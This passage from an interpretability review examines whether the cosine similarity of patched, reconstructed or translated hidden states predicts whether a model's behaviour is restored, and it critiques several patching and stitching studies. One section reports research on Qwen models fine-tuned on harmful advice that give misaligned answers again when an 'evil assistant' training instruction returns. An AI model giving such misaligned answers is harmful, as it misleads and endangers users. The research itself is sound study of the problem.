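Oddly, the reconstructions also gave a cross-entropy about 0.20 lower than the model's own hidden states did. Zeng and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method. For patching, it would be a departure from the target, like a constructed state that scores above the true-state ceiling. The reconstructions also moved the model's output probabilities much further from the original than a standard autoencoder's did, with a KL of 495 against 109. When the researchers retrained part of the autoencoder to preserve the model's outputs, the KL fell to 98 and the cross-entropy rose to slightly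 above the original model's.

### Plateaus

A large error sometimes has almost no effect on the output. Heimersheim reported this before his paper with Lee, under the name Stefan, in *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. He took the hidden state at the last token of a short text, early in GPT-2 small, and rotated it towards a random vector without changing its length. The KL barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a cosine similarity of only 0.77.

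KL grows with the square of a small change, which partly explains any flat start. But this can't fully explain the plateau here, because KL rose at once when the same kind of rotation started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real states. The plateau seems to be a property of the states the model actually produces.

Heimersheim proposes error correction as the explanation. Many researchers think that a language model stores far more features than its hidden state has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Each active feature then interferes a little with the others, and the model has to suppress interference that falls below some threshold. A random error would spread thinly over thousands of features and stay below the threshold for each, while an error concentrated on a few features would cross it at a smaller size.

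He initially found support for the second half of this idea, because rotating a state towards another real state ended the plateau earlier than rotating it towards a random vector. He later said he was less confident in this comparison, because baseline effects that he and Lee discovered might explain most of the difference. He also said the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on states it never normally produces.

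Lee and Heimersheim also found plateaus along the directions of autoencoder errors, followed by a steadier rise in KL. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, the KL stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two real states at that layer was 82.

On a plateau, patched states with cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.99 to the original can produce nearly the same output, so similarity barely predicts recovery there. Past the plateau's edge, a slightly larger error can change the output a lot. A correlation measured across many patches would therefore depend on how many fell on the plateau and how many fell beyond it.

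A plateau also can't extend equally far in every direction. In the two-coordinate example, training rotated the hidden state by less than 6 degrees. If that rotation is enough to produce a new behaviour, the later layers must respond to it, even if a random rotation of 30 degrees doesn't change their output. A plateau could therefore make a patch robust to random noise, but not to losing the part of the state that training changed.

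### Measured changes against the first-order estimate

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured how quickly the first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. They damaged prompts, for example by deleting words or scrambling their letters, and called an example repaired if the model still gave the right answer and failed if it didn't. They tested five instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, plus small transformers, without multilayer perceptrons, that they had trained on number sequences.

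Garg and Beck took the difference between the damaged and clean states at the final position, added a fraction of it to the clean state, and patched in the result. They then compared the actual change in a logit with the first-order estimate. With a quarter of the difference added, the estimate was close for both groups. With the full difference added, it was much further off for the failed examples. One passage of the paper gives a factor of about eight, and another gives about four.

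They argue that failed examples enter regions of higher curvature, rather than just lying further from the clean state. Their evidence is that the ratio between the two groups' deviations from the estimate grows with the step size, from about 2 at a quarter of the difference to about 4 at the full difference. A purely quadratic term can't explain this growth, though, because it would increase by the same factor in both groups and leave the ratio constant.

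The growing ratio is therefore evidence of terms beyond the second order. These terms grow faster than lower-order ones as the error gets longer, so longer errors could produce the pattern without any difference in curvature. In the larger of the small transformers, the failed states were indeed much further from the clean state. Their cosine with it had fallen to about 0.40 by the last layer, while that of repaired examples stayed near 0.95.

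The same experiments tested whether cosine similarity predicts success. In the small transformers, it separated repaired from failed examples well, even among prompts with the same amount of damage. A randomly chosen repaired example had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen failed one with probability 0.80 to 0.95 (the area under the ROC curve). In the pretrained models, the result depended on the task. Repaired and failed examples often had similar cosines on two multiple-choice tests and under milder kinds of damage, and a linear probe on the whole hidden state predicted success better. These states came from damaged prompts, so reconstructions might behave differently.

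### Restoring an output by an unused route

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that replacing a state's component along a single direction can produce the expected output by activating a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on normal inputs. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and

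output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third transmits the input's effect to the output.

Suppose a donor run has input 5, a receiver run has input 1, and we patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's component along this direction is 5/√2 and the receiver's is 1/√2. Replacing the receiver's component with the donor's adds (2, 2, 0) to the receiver's state (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the donor run, although the third neuron still has the receiver's value.

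| Hidden state | Source | Cosine with donor's state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 5) | Donor | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Receiver | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 1) | Patch along the halfway direction | 0.76 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 5) | Patch of the third neuron | 0.83 | 5 |
| (5, 0, 1) | Patch of the first two neurons | 0.83 | 1 |

Cosine similarity does not predict recovery here. The unpatched receiver has a cosine similarity of 1 but produces the wrong output, while patching along the halfway direction gives the lowest cosine similarity but fully restores the output. Patching both of the first two neurons completely has no effect, although patching one direction within them changes the output.

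Makelov and colleagues looked for this illusion in GPT-2 using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They then split it into a part that affects the next weight matrix's output and a part that doesn't, which lies in the matrix's null space. If patching only the first part had a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, they counted the result as an illusion. They concluded that patching along directions needs additional evidence, not that it is unsuitable in general.

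Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct explanations. In the three-neuron network, the correct direction is the third neuron, (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the second part changes it to 1.8. That is 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

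Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patches in its multilayer perceptrons produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in the margin, which can be large even when the top answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because they see these effects as facts about how networks represent information.

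The objection to the test seems right, but the original concern remains, because in the state (3, 2, 1) the second neuron has a value that no input gives it, however one splits the direction. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to restore the output, but the patch points to the wrong neurons if the aim is to find out how the network normally copies its input.

### Harmless and harmful departures

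Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, build a broader account around this dependence on purpose. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the range of states the model naturally produces for the relevant class of inputs. Even combining parts of two natural states can produce a divergent one. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a point outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre.

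A departure is harmless to many claims if the later layers give the same output with or without it. Grant and colleagues call the set of such departures the behavioural null space. Both (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) differ from the donor's state only by a vector that the output weights map to zero, so neither harms a claim about the output. The difference between them matters only for a claim about which neuron carries the input.

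Harmful departures can activate hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues showed this with a second small network, which has three units that each output zero unless their input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' outputs is above zero. Natural class A states activate the first or second unit, and natural class B states activate none. When the researchers added the average difference between the two classes to each of two class B states, the network assigned both to class A. The first unit produced one of these results, as it might for a natural class A state, but the other came from the third unit, which no natural state activates.

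A harmful departure can also leave the output unchanged until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value to the network, it still classified the patched state that had activated the third unit as class A while the context value was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the patched state switched to class C, although no natural state would do so in that range. A test using only context values below 0.75 would have missed this error.

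They also measured three common methods in real models: adding an average difference, inserting autoencoder reconstructions and patching along learned directions. All three produced states further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. The researchers stress that this divergence doesn't invalidate the methods. But in a separate synthetic task, learned directions that produced more divergent states during training tended to work less well on new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy.

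It would be too strict to require that a patched state be one the model could produce from some prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under fairly general assumptions that adding a steering vector to a model's hidden states almost surely produces states that no prompt could produce. Patching between checkpoints raises a similar problem even when the copy is perfect, because the receiver may never produce a state that is natural for the donor.

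Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing a patch in several contexts. Comparing a constructed state with the donor's real state is also useful. If both activate the same later components and have the same effect across varied prompts, the constructed state is less likely to be restoring the behaviour through an otherwise unused pathway.

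## Experiments that insert closely matched states

Two errors of equal size can have very different effects, so the surest test of a closely matched state is to insert it and let the model run. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) ran this test on two small open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (the numbers are parameter counts). They wanted to know whether one model could pass its partly finished reasoning to another as hidden states instead of text.

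### Translating states between two Pythia models

Both models received the same prompt, which contained some background text and a question that takes several steps of reasoning to answer. A linear map turned the smaller model's hidden states at layer 8 into states for layer 16 of the larger model. Zhang and Xin fixed these layers, each about two-thirds of the way through its model, before the final run instead of picking whichever worked best. Because both models split text into the same tokens, each translated state had an exact counterpart in the larger model.

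The translated states closely matched the real ones, which were scaled to length 1. Averaged over random seeds, the cosine similarity was 0.974 and the variance explained was 0.883.

The larger model then answered 396 questions. Zhang and Xin counted an answer as right if the expected word or phrase appeared anywhere in the generated text. The rule was generous, but neither model had been trained to follow instructions, and no output in any condition consisted of just the expected answer.

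| What happened at layer 16 of the larger model | Share right | Right answers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 0.0884 | 35 |
| No insertion, but text from the smaller model replaced the background text | 0.0833 | 33 |
| Translated states added at low strength | 0.0926 | 37 |
| Translated states mixed with the real ones (strength 0.30) | 0.0488 | 19 |
| Translated states replaced the real ones | 0.0025 | 1 |
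| The same, rescaled to the real states' length | 0.0076 | 3 |
| The model's own states, reinserted | 0.0884 | 35 |
| Random vectors of the real states' length | 0 | 0 |
| Zero vectors | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Translated states from a different question | 0.0052 | 2 of 383 |

Adding the translated states at low strength raised the score by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.3, so there was no clear benefit. Replacing the real states with the translated ones eliminated almost all of the correct answers.

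### What the controls rule out

Reinserting the larger model's own states tests the patching procedure. If the code had overwritten the wrong positions or disturbed something else, the score would have changed, but it stayed exactly the same. This control also gives the true-state ceiling, which is the score a perfect map would reach, because the map's target was the larger model's own state on the same prompt.

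The zero vectors show how the model performs when the site contains nothing. With them, the model got one question right, the same as with the translated states before rescaling. The scores match because Zhang and Xin had trained the map on states of length 1, so its outputs had an average length of about 0.85, while the real states averaged 68.7. Inserting a vector that short is close to deleting the state. The figure of 0.0025 is therefore very little evidence of how good the translation was. The rescaled version, with three right answers, is the fair test.

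Inserting random vectors of the correct length is most useful as a control when an insertion succeeds, because it can show that the success depended on the vector's content and not only its length. Here the translated states also failed, so the control mainly shows that they did hardly better than random vectors.

In the shuffled control, each question received the translated states of another question with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Xin left out 13 questions that had no partner of the same length. If states from the right question had worked better than states from the wrong one, the translated states must have carried information specific to the question. Zhang and Xin conclude that they did, because shuffling was as destructive as replacement. That inference seems backwards to me, since three right answers out of 396 with the matched states and two out of 383 with the shuffled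 ones give no sign of a difference. With both scores so close to zero, the control could hardly have detected one.

### Why the damage is better evidence than the missing benefit

In the text condition, the smaller model read the background text and wrote up to 128 tokens about it, and the larger model answered from those tokens and the question. The larger model got 33 questions right, compared with 35 when it had the original background. The lack of a benefit from inserting states therefore means little, because ordinary text from the smaller model didn't help either. The smaller model may have had nothing useful to pass on, or the larger one may have been too weak to use it.

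A more basic problem is that the map's target was the larger model's own state, so a perfect translation would have changed nothing and produced 35 right answers again. Any improvement would have had to come from the translation's errors. The low-strength addition used a strength of 0.01, which suggests that it changed the states by at most about 1% of their length.

Inserting states with an average cosine similarity of 0.974 to the real ones, rescaled to the right length, reduced the score by 8.1 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 9.7). Reinserting the real states by the same procedure did not reduce it, so the procedure itself is unlikely to explain the drop. A cosine similarity of 0.97 therefore does not guarantee that a state will work, at least for this pair of models at this layer.

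We can't tell from the experiment why the states failed. A cosine of 0.974 leaves an error of about 23% of the state's length, and Zhang and Xin didn't insert random errors of that size for comparison. That cosine is also an average, so the translation may have been much worse at a few positions.

The 35 right answers are also hard to interpret. Zhang and Xin examined 65 outputs that a looser rule had accepted but that were not exact matches. Only 5 gave the correct answer in a wordy form, all from the text condition. In 29, the expected answer appeared by accident, and in 31 the rule had matched something other than the answer, such as part of a longer word. The stricter rule behind the table excludes matches inside longer words but not accidental mentions. Some of the lost "right answers" may therefore have been accidental mentions that disappeared when the model stopped writing about the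 topic, which is still serious damage but not necessarily a loss of reasoning.

### Rotating a state to a chosen cosine

Zhang and Xin used only one map, so they could not show how performance changes as the match gets worse. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) varied the match directly in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, as a control for a different experiment.

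Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps (a chain of thought) and 8.7% when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The researchers took the hidden state of a single token from the written steps, patched it into the last position of the answer-only prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the written steps at half of the layers. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, but that figure reflects the many attempts at each problem. A typical patch succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer.

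The control used about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems. Each patched state was rotated in a random direction until it had a chosen cosine similarity with the original, while its length was kept the same. The result measured was how many patches still led to the right answer.

| Cosine with the original state | Length of error, as a share of the state's length | Right answers still recovered |
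|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 1.41 | 20.7% |

In this experiment, similarity clearly predicts whether a patch restores the model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the cosine similarity.

Success declines surprisingly slowly. At a cosine of 0.75, the error, relative to the length of the state, is three times that of the Pythia translation, yet most of the patches still work. One likely reason is that random errors fall mostly in directions that later layers respond to weakly, while a translation's errors may not. The patches also changed only one position, whereas Zhang and Xin replaced the states of the whole prompt.

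A patch may also have worked simply by making the model start writing out steps, which it could already do well. When a patch led the model to write out a full solution, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only a final answer. States from the first quarter of the written steps worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), although the model had done less of the calculation at that earlier stage. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the early states contain information for solving the problem, but many of them may only have prompted the model to write out steps. Such a simple signal could survive a lot of noise, which would also help to explain why entirely random vectors still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases, though some of these were probably problems that the model could solve directly.

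The table overstates how much noise would reduce the success rate of all patches. It includes only patches that had succeeded before the rotation, so noise could only turn successes into failures. Mehrafarin and colleagues left out the failed patches because noise might have made some of them succeed by chance, which is a sensible precaution if the aim is to test whether content matters.

The most important gap in the table for our question is between cosines of 0.75 and 1, where most reconstructed and translated states in the studies above fall. We can't tell from the test whether a state with a cosine of 0.99 works better than one with 0.95.

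### Transfer between different architectures

The two Pythia models share a design and a tokeniser. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried translating states between models from different developers: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and the encoder of FLAN-T5. Unlike the other three, the FLAN-T5 encoder lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

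A small neural network translated states from the middle of one model to the middle of another. Cárdenas Piepereit tested the match by retrieval, checking for each of 20 new questions whether the translated state was closer to the target model's real state for that question than to its states for the other 19. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

The insertion test used the prompt "Answer:", with no question. Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the translated state for one of ten questions, then let the target model generate 25 tokens. An insertion succeeded if the average hidden state of the generated text was closest to the original question's state. The control inserted the translated state of a different question.

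| Models | Retrieval | Success with the right question's state | Success with another question's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Retrieval from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 was at chance, so the insertion test did not include that pair. The other three pairs had retrieval scores of 45% or 50%, a difference of one question out of 20, but only one pair showed any effect of insertion.

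Even that effect is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs, but the test treated the 30 trials as independent when they were ten questions run three times each with different random seeds. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the p-value indicates. The generated texts were also only loosely related to the questions. The state for "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation of a triangle's area, and the state for a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs animals have.

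The two failures with Mistral are hard to interpret because the experiment has no true-state ceiling, which would be the result of placing Mistral's own state for a question in the same "Answer:" prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit lists several possible causes, including the choice of layer and the compression of Mistral's weights to 4 bits, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

In the same study, almost any two words initially had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 in the models that read from left to right, because the state at the first token was enormous and nearly the same for every input. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore left that position out of the average. Replacing the state there also ruined the rest of the generated text. If Pythia has a similar state at the first token, replacing it could have caused part of the damage in Zhang and Xin's experiment, though they did not test this.

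CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was 0.013 to 0.015, but between untrained versions of the same two models, with random weights, it was 0.81 to 0.82. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. A score based on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models was higher for the trained pair, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained pair, at 0.05 to 0.06.

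These results need independent replication. Cárdenas Piepereit is the sole author, and AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistics, drafted the paper and acted as its internal reviewers. The raw outputs are public, so others can at least check the analysis.

### Compressed states

Compressing a model's own states can also produce a reconstruction. *Alignment is Localized* tests this on a small sample of 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It takes the states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layer 9, keeps only the four directions that best approximate the full set of states, and inserts the result into the base model. The mean effect on the margin between the two responses was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the uncompressed states.

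*Alignment is Localized* gives incompatible figures for the share of variance these four directions contain, about 15% in the text and 0.986 in the table of results. If 15% is correct, a very poor reconstruction had the full effect, so a high reconstruction score was unnecessary. If 98.6% is correct, a close reconstruction worked well, as expected. The higher figure is plausible because the method as described doesn't subtract the mean, so a large shared component could account for most of the total.

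The margin may also be a misleading readout because it sums log-probabilities over entire responses, so it depends on their lengths. A patch that made the model worse at predicting text in general could shift the margin a lot if one response was longer than the other. The paper reports that random noise had almost no effect, which is evidence against this explanation. Still, it is hard to see how four directions shared by all tokens could preserve much about each token. We also can't calculate recovery from the effect without the tuned model's own margin.

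Natural language autoencoders compress a hidden state into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a description of a hidden state. A second model uses only that description to produce a vector, which should match the original state.

Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write descriptions that lead to a small error. Its reward is, apart from a logarithmic adjustment,

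reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

with all states scaled to length 1. The second model learns to reduce the same error by ordinary regression. The finished autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

This reward favours any text from which the second model can rebuild the directions in which states vary most. The text can be false, and inserting the rebuilt state can have a different effect from inserting the original. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the first model for drifting too far from that starting point.

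Other researchers later used the released code to test how much these starting summaries matter. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that they had asked Claude to make false. After the initial training, the first explained 0.61 of the variance and the second 0.33. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of this gap, with final scores of 0.70 and 0.68. The descriptions still differed in accuracy, as another Claude model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text to be true and 0.7% of the second's.

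The false summaries probably still contained the information that mattered most for the score. They nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the final token reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways that the second model learned to decode. The test did not insert either autoencoder's states into Qwen, so we don't know whether they would have had the same effect there.

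Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested insertion on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". They took the description of the state at the line break, rewrote it to be about a mouse, rebuilt the state from the new text, rescaled it and put it in place of the original. The rhyme didn't change. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same procedure consistently produced "mouse". It used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had found the model planning its rhyme.

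The choice of layer may explain the difference, but the models and the accuracy of their autoencoders also differed. Inserting a real state from a couplet about a mouse at the same site in Opus would have shown whether the site or the reconstruction caused the failure.

Another approach worked better in Opus. The researchers reconstructed states from the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the real state. This changed the rhyme about half of the time. Taking the difference cancels errors that the reconstructions share, and adding it modifies the real state instead of replacing it. A reconstruction may therefore be too inaccurate to replace a state but still be useful for calculating how to change it.

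### Similarity and the return of a trained behaviour

The best evidence that hidden-state similarity can predict behaviour comes from an experiment without any patching. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied inoculation prompting, a technique for limiting the side effects of fine-tuning. It adds an instruction during training, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", that openly asks for an unwanted behaviour. Developers hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it.

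This only partly works. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with this instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Some other prompts also brought the behaviour back.

To predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the model's reply. They calculated its cosine similarity to the average state of the training examples, then compared that similarity with how often each prompt brought the behaviour back. As an alternative predictor, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the training instruction. They repeated all this with a harmless behaviour (writing in capital letters). The table gives the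 rank correlation between each predictor and the rate of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These correlations are high, and the design avoids some obvious sources of error. Each figure comes from a single layer, and similarity and behaviour were measured with different questions. However, the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which could inflate the results. They describe the prompts used to choose it as held out, which would reduce the problem if the main results come from other prompts.

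The result may not hold for constructed states. Every state in the experiment came from the model reading a real prompt, so the differences between states reflected the model's own processing. A reconstruction's error can have other sources, such as the limits of a linear map. The prompt also affected both the measured state and the reply, so the two could vary together even if the state had little influence on the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A next step would be to patch the state from a prompt that triggers the behaviour into a run with a neutral prompt.

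### What counts as prediction

If similarity predicts recovery, then among patches we haven't run yet, those with higher similarity scores should tend to recover more. A correlation between the two can be high without meeting this standard, most easily when it combines patches from several layers. These invented results show how:

| Layer | Cosine | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
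| 8 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The correlation across all six patches is 0.92, but within each layer it is −1. Anyone who used the cosine to choose between two candidate states for layer 8 would therefore pick the worse one. The high overall correlation reflects only differences between layers, and the researcher already knows which layer is being patched. Layers can easily differ in both cosine and restoration, because the size of the shared component and the amount of computation left after the patch both change with depth.

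Combining results from different models can cause the same problem. In each of the three Claude models, the descriptions from natural language autoencoders became more informative during training as the variance explained rose. Yet Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained of the three models and the best results on four of the five description tests. Someone who had only one autoencoder from each model could easily conclude that higher variance explained goes with worse descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret, and the tests evaluated descriptions, not patches.

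A prediction also needs testing on patches that were not used to choose the layer or the score. Suppose a researcher runs 12 patches at each of 28 layers, and similarity has no relationship with recovery at any of them. Chance alone would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the highest of 28 independent correlations would average about 0.6. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers that average somewhat, but a correlation of 0.5 at the best layer would still be very weak evidence that similarity predicts recovery unless new patches gave a similar result.

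The new patches should come from new prompts. Mehrafarin and colleagues' 65,000 patches came from only 100 problems, and patches from an easy problem will tend to succeed together. If a researcher fits the prediction on some patches from a problem and tests it on others, the test partly measures whether the researcher already knows how easy that problem is.

The relationship between similarity and behaviour can weaken when the candidates are very similar, as it did for the copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds. The test patches should therefore cover the same range of similarity scores as the states the researcher has to choose between.

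A suitable experiment would construct several approximations of each donor state, varying in quality, and insert them all at the same site. It would then compare the recovery from each with the recovery from the true state, which serves as the ceiling. The researcher could fit the relationship between similarity and recovery on one set of prompts, then test on another set whether it predicts recovery better than the site's average does. For a training run, the test should also include intermediate checkpoints, since a relationship that holds for the final model may not hold earlier in training.

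## Maps trained to match states and maps trained to preserve outputs

Zhang and Xin trained the map between their two Pythia models to reproduce the larger model's hidden states, and inserting the map's output eliminated almost all of the right answers. That training did not use the larger model's later layers. A researcher could instead run each translated state through those layers and adjust the map until the model's output is right. The map can then avoid even small errors in directions that affect the model's output, while making large errors in directions that hardly affect it. But because the map no longer has to match the larger model's states, it can also produce the right output from a donor state that lacks the relevant information.

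### How model stitching works

Most of the evidence on such maps comes from model stitching, which takes five steps:

1. Take two trained networks, a donor A and a receiver B, and choose a layer in each.
2. Freeze A's layers up to the chosen one and B's layers after the chosen one, so that their weights can't change.
3. Put a small trainable map T between them, usually an affine one.
4. Run training inputs through A's layers, then T, then B's layers, and adjust only T.
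5. Measure how well the joined network does on new inputs, and compare this with B's own score.

Stitching is in effect an insertion that replaces a whole layer of the receiver's states. Laubrock stitched without a map when he combined one checkpoint's lower layers with another's upper layers. Separately trained networks need a map between them, and it has to be simple because a powerful one could solve the task by itself.

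### Three training objectives

Let h_A and h_B be the two networks' states for the same input, and let B(h) be the probabilities that B's later layers compute from a state h. Researchers have trained T with three kinds of loss, each averaged over the training inputs:

| Objective | Loss | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Match the state | ‖T(h_A) − h_B‖ | T can rebuild the receiver's state from the donor's |
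| Match the output | KL(B(h_B) ‖ B(T(h_A))) | The later layers give their usual output on the mapped states |
| Do the task | −log of the probability that B(T(h_A)) gives the right answer | The joined network can solve the task |

Csiszárik and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, called the first objective direct matching and grouped the other two as task loss matching because their results were highly correlated. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* found that those two can behave differently. One reason to distinguish them is that task training rewards T for correcting the receiver's mistakes, which output matching rewards it for reproducing. A task-trained map can therefore score above the true-state ceiling on accuracy without recovering the receiver's behaviour.

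*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, using a small nonlinear network as the map. Training the map to match the final features gave consistently higher accuracy than training it to match the states at the joined layer. With DINOv2 as the donor, the joined network could beat both original models.

There is also a compromise between matching the state and matching the output. *Grounding Functional Similarity* trains T to match the receiver's states at the joined layer and at later layers, up to the last one before the classifier:

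loss = Σ cₗ ‖Bₗ(T(h_A)) − Bₗ(h_B)‖ / ‖Bₗ(h_B)‖

Here Bₗ(h) is the state at layer l when the receiver continues from h, and the weights cₗ add up to 1. A low loss requires the receiver to process the mapped state as usual and reach its usual answer. In most of the tests on convolutional image networks, this loss produced about as much agreement with the receiver's outputs as output matching did, and more than direct matching did.

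### When the map supplies the missing information

A joined network can perform well even when the donor's states don't contain the information the receiver learned to use. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built such cases in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. In one, the donor had learned to classify plain coloured images, with ten colours for ten classes, and the receiver had learned to classify grey handwritten digits. They trained the map on the coloured images, which contained no digits, and the joined network labelled every test image correctly.

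They also replaced the donor with random numbers. For each class, they drew one random vector and used many noisy copies of it as "hidden states".

| Donor states | What the receiver had learned to classify | Joined network | Receiver alone, on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | Handwritten digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Ten classes of photographs | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Noisy clusters | ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76.1% |

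The last two rows give results for the best layer. The important result is that the joined networks work at all. The two accuracy columns refer to different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that the joined networks are better classifiers.

Smith and colleagues think this happens because the donor states form well-separated clusters. In a space of at least nine dimensions, an affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten targets. T can therefore send the "red" cluster to a state that the receiver classifies as 0, the "green" cluster to one that it classifies as 1, and so on. The training labels determine which cluster goes with which digit. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise to the clusters, which supports this explanation. They also joined a digit classifier to itself and trained T with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 should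 be classified as an 8. This worked too, especially at later layers.

Some stitches failed. The noisy clusters gave less than 5% accuracy when stitched into the ImageNet network before its first or second block. A donor trained on images with misleading textures reached only 49% in the same receiver, compared with the receiver's own 76%. Failure is ambiguous, though, because training may have missed a better map.

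The problem could be worse for the behaviours in patching experiments, which are often measured as a margin between two answers. Suppose we train a map T on statements labelled true or false, and the true ones happen to be longer. If the donor's states encode length, T can turn them into states that make the receiver answer correctly. Recovery would then be high even if the donor couldn't tell true statements from false ones.

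### Controls for what the map adds

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, recommend direct matching. They found that a task-trained map can make another layer look more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. They attribute this to the map producing states outside the receiver's normal range, which direct matching penalises.

Matching states directly doesn't remove the problem, however. *Grounding Functional Similarity* added coloured pixels to small photographs, with the colour indicating the class. Neither the donor nor the receiver had seen these pixels in training, but the map T could use them to match the two. When the researchers swapped the colours between classes in the test images, agreement with the receiver's own outputs fell under all the objectives, including direct matching. A map can therefore learn to rely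 on a correlation in its training inputs even when it is trained to match states.

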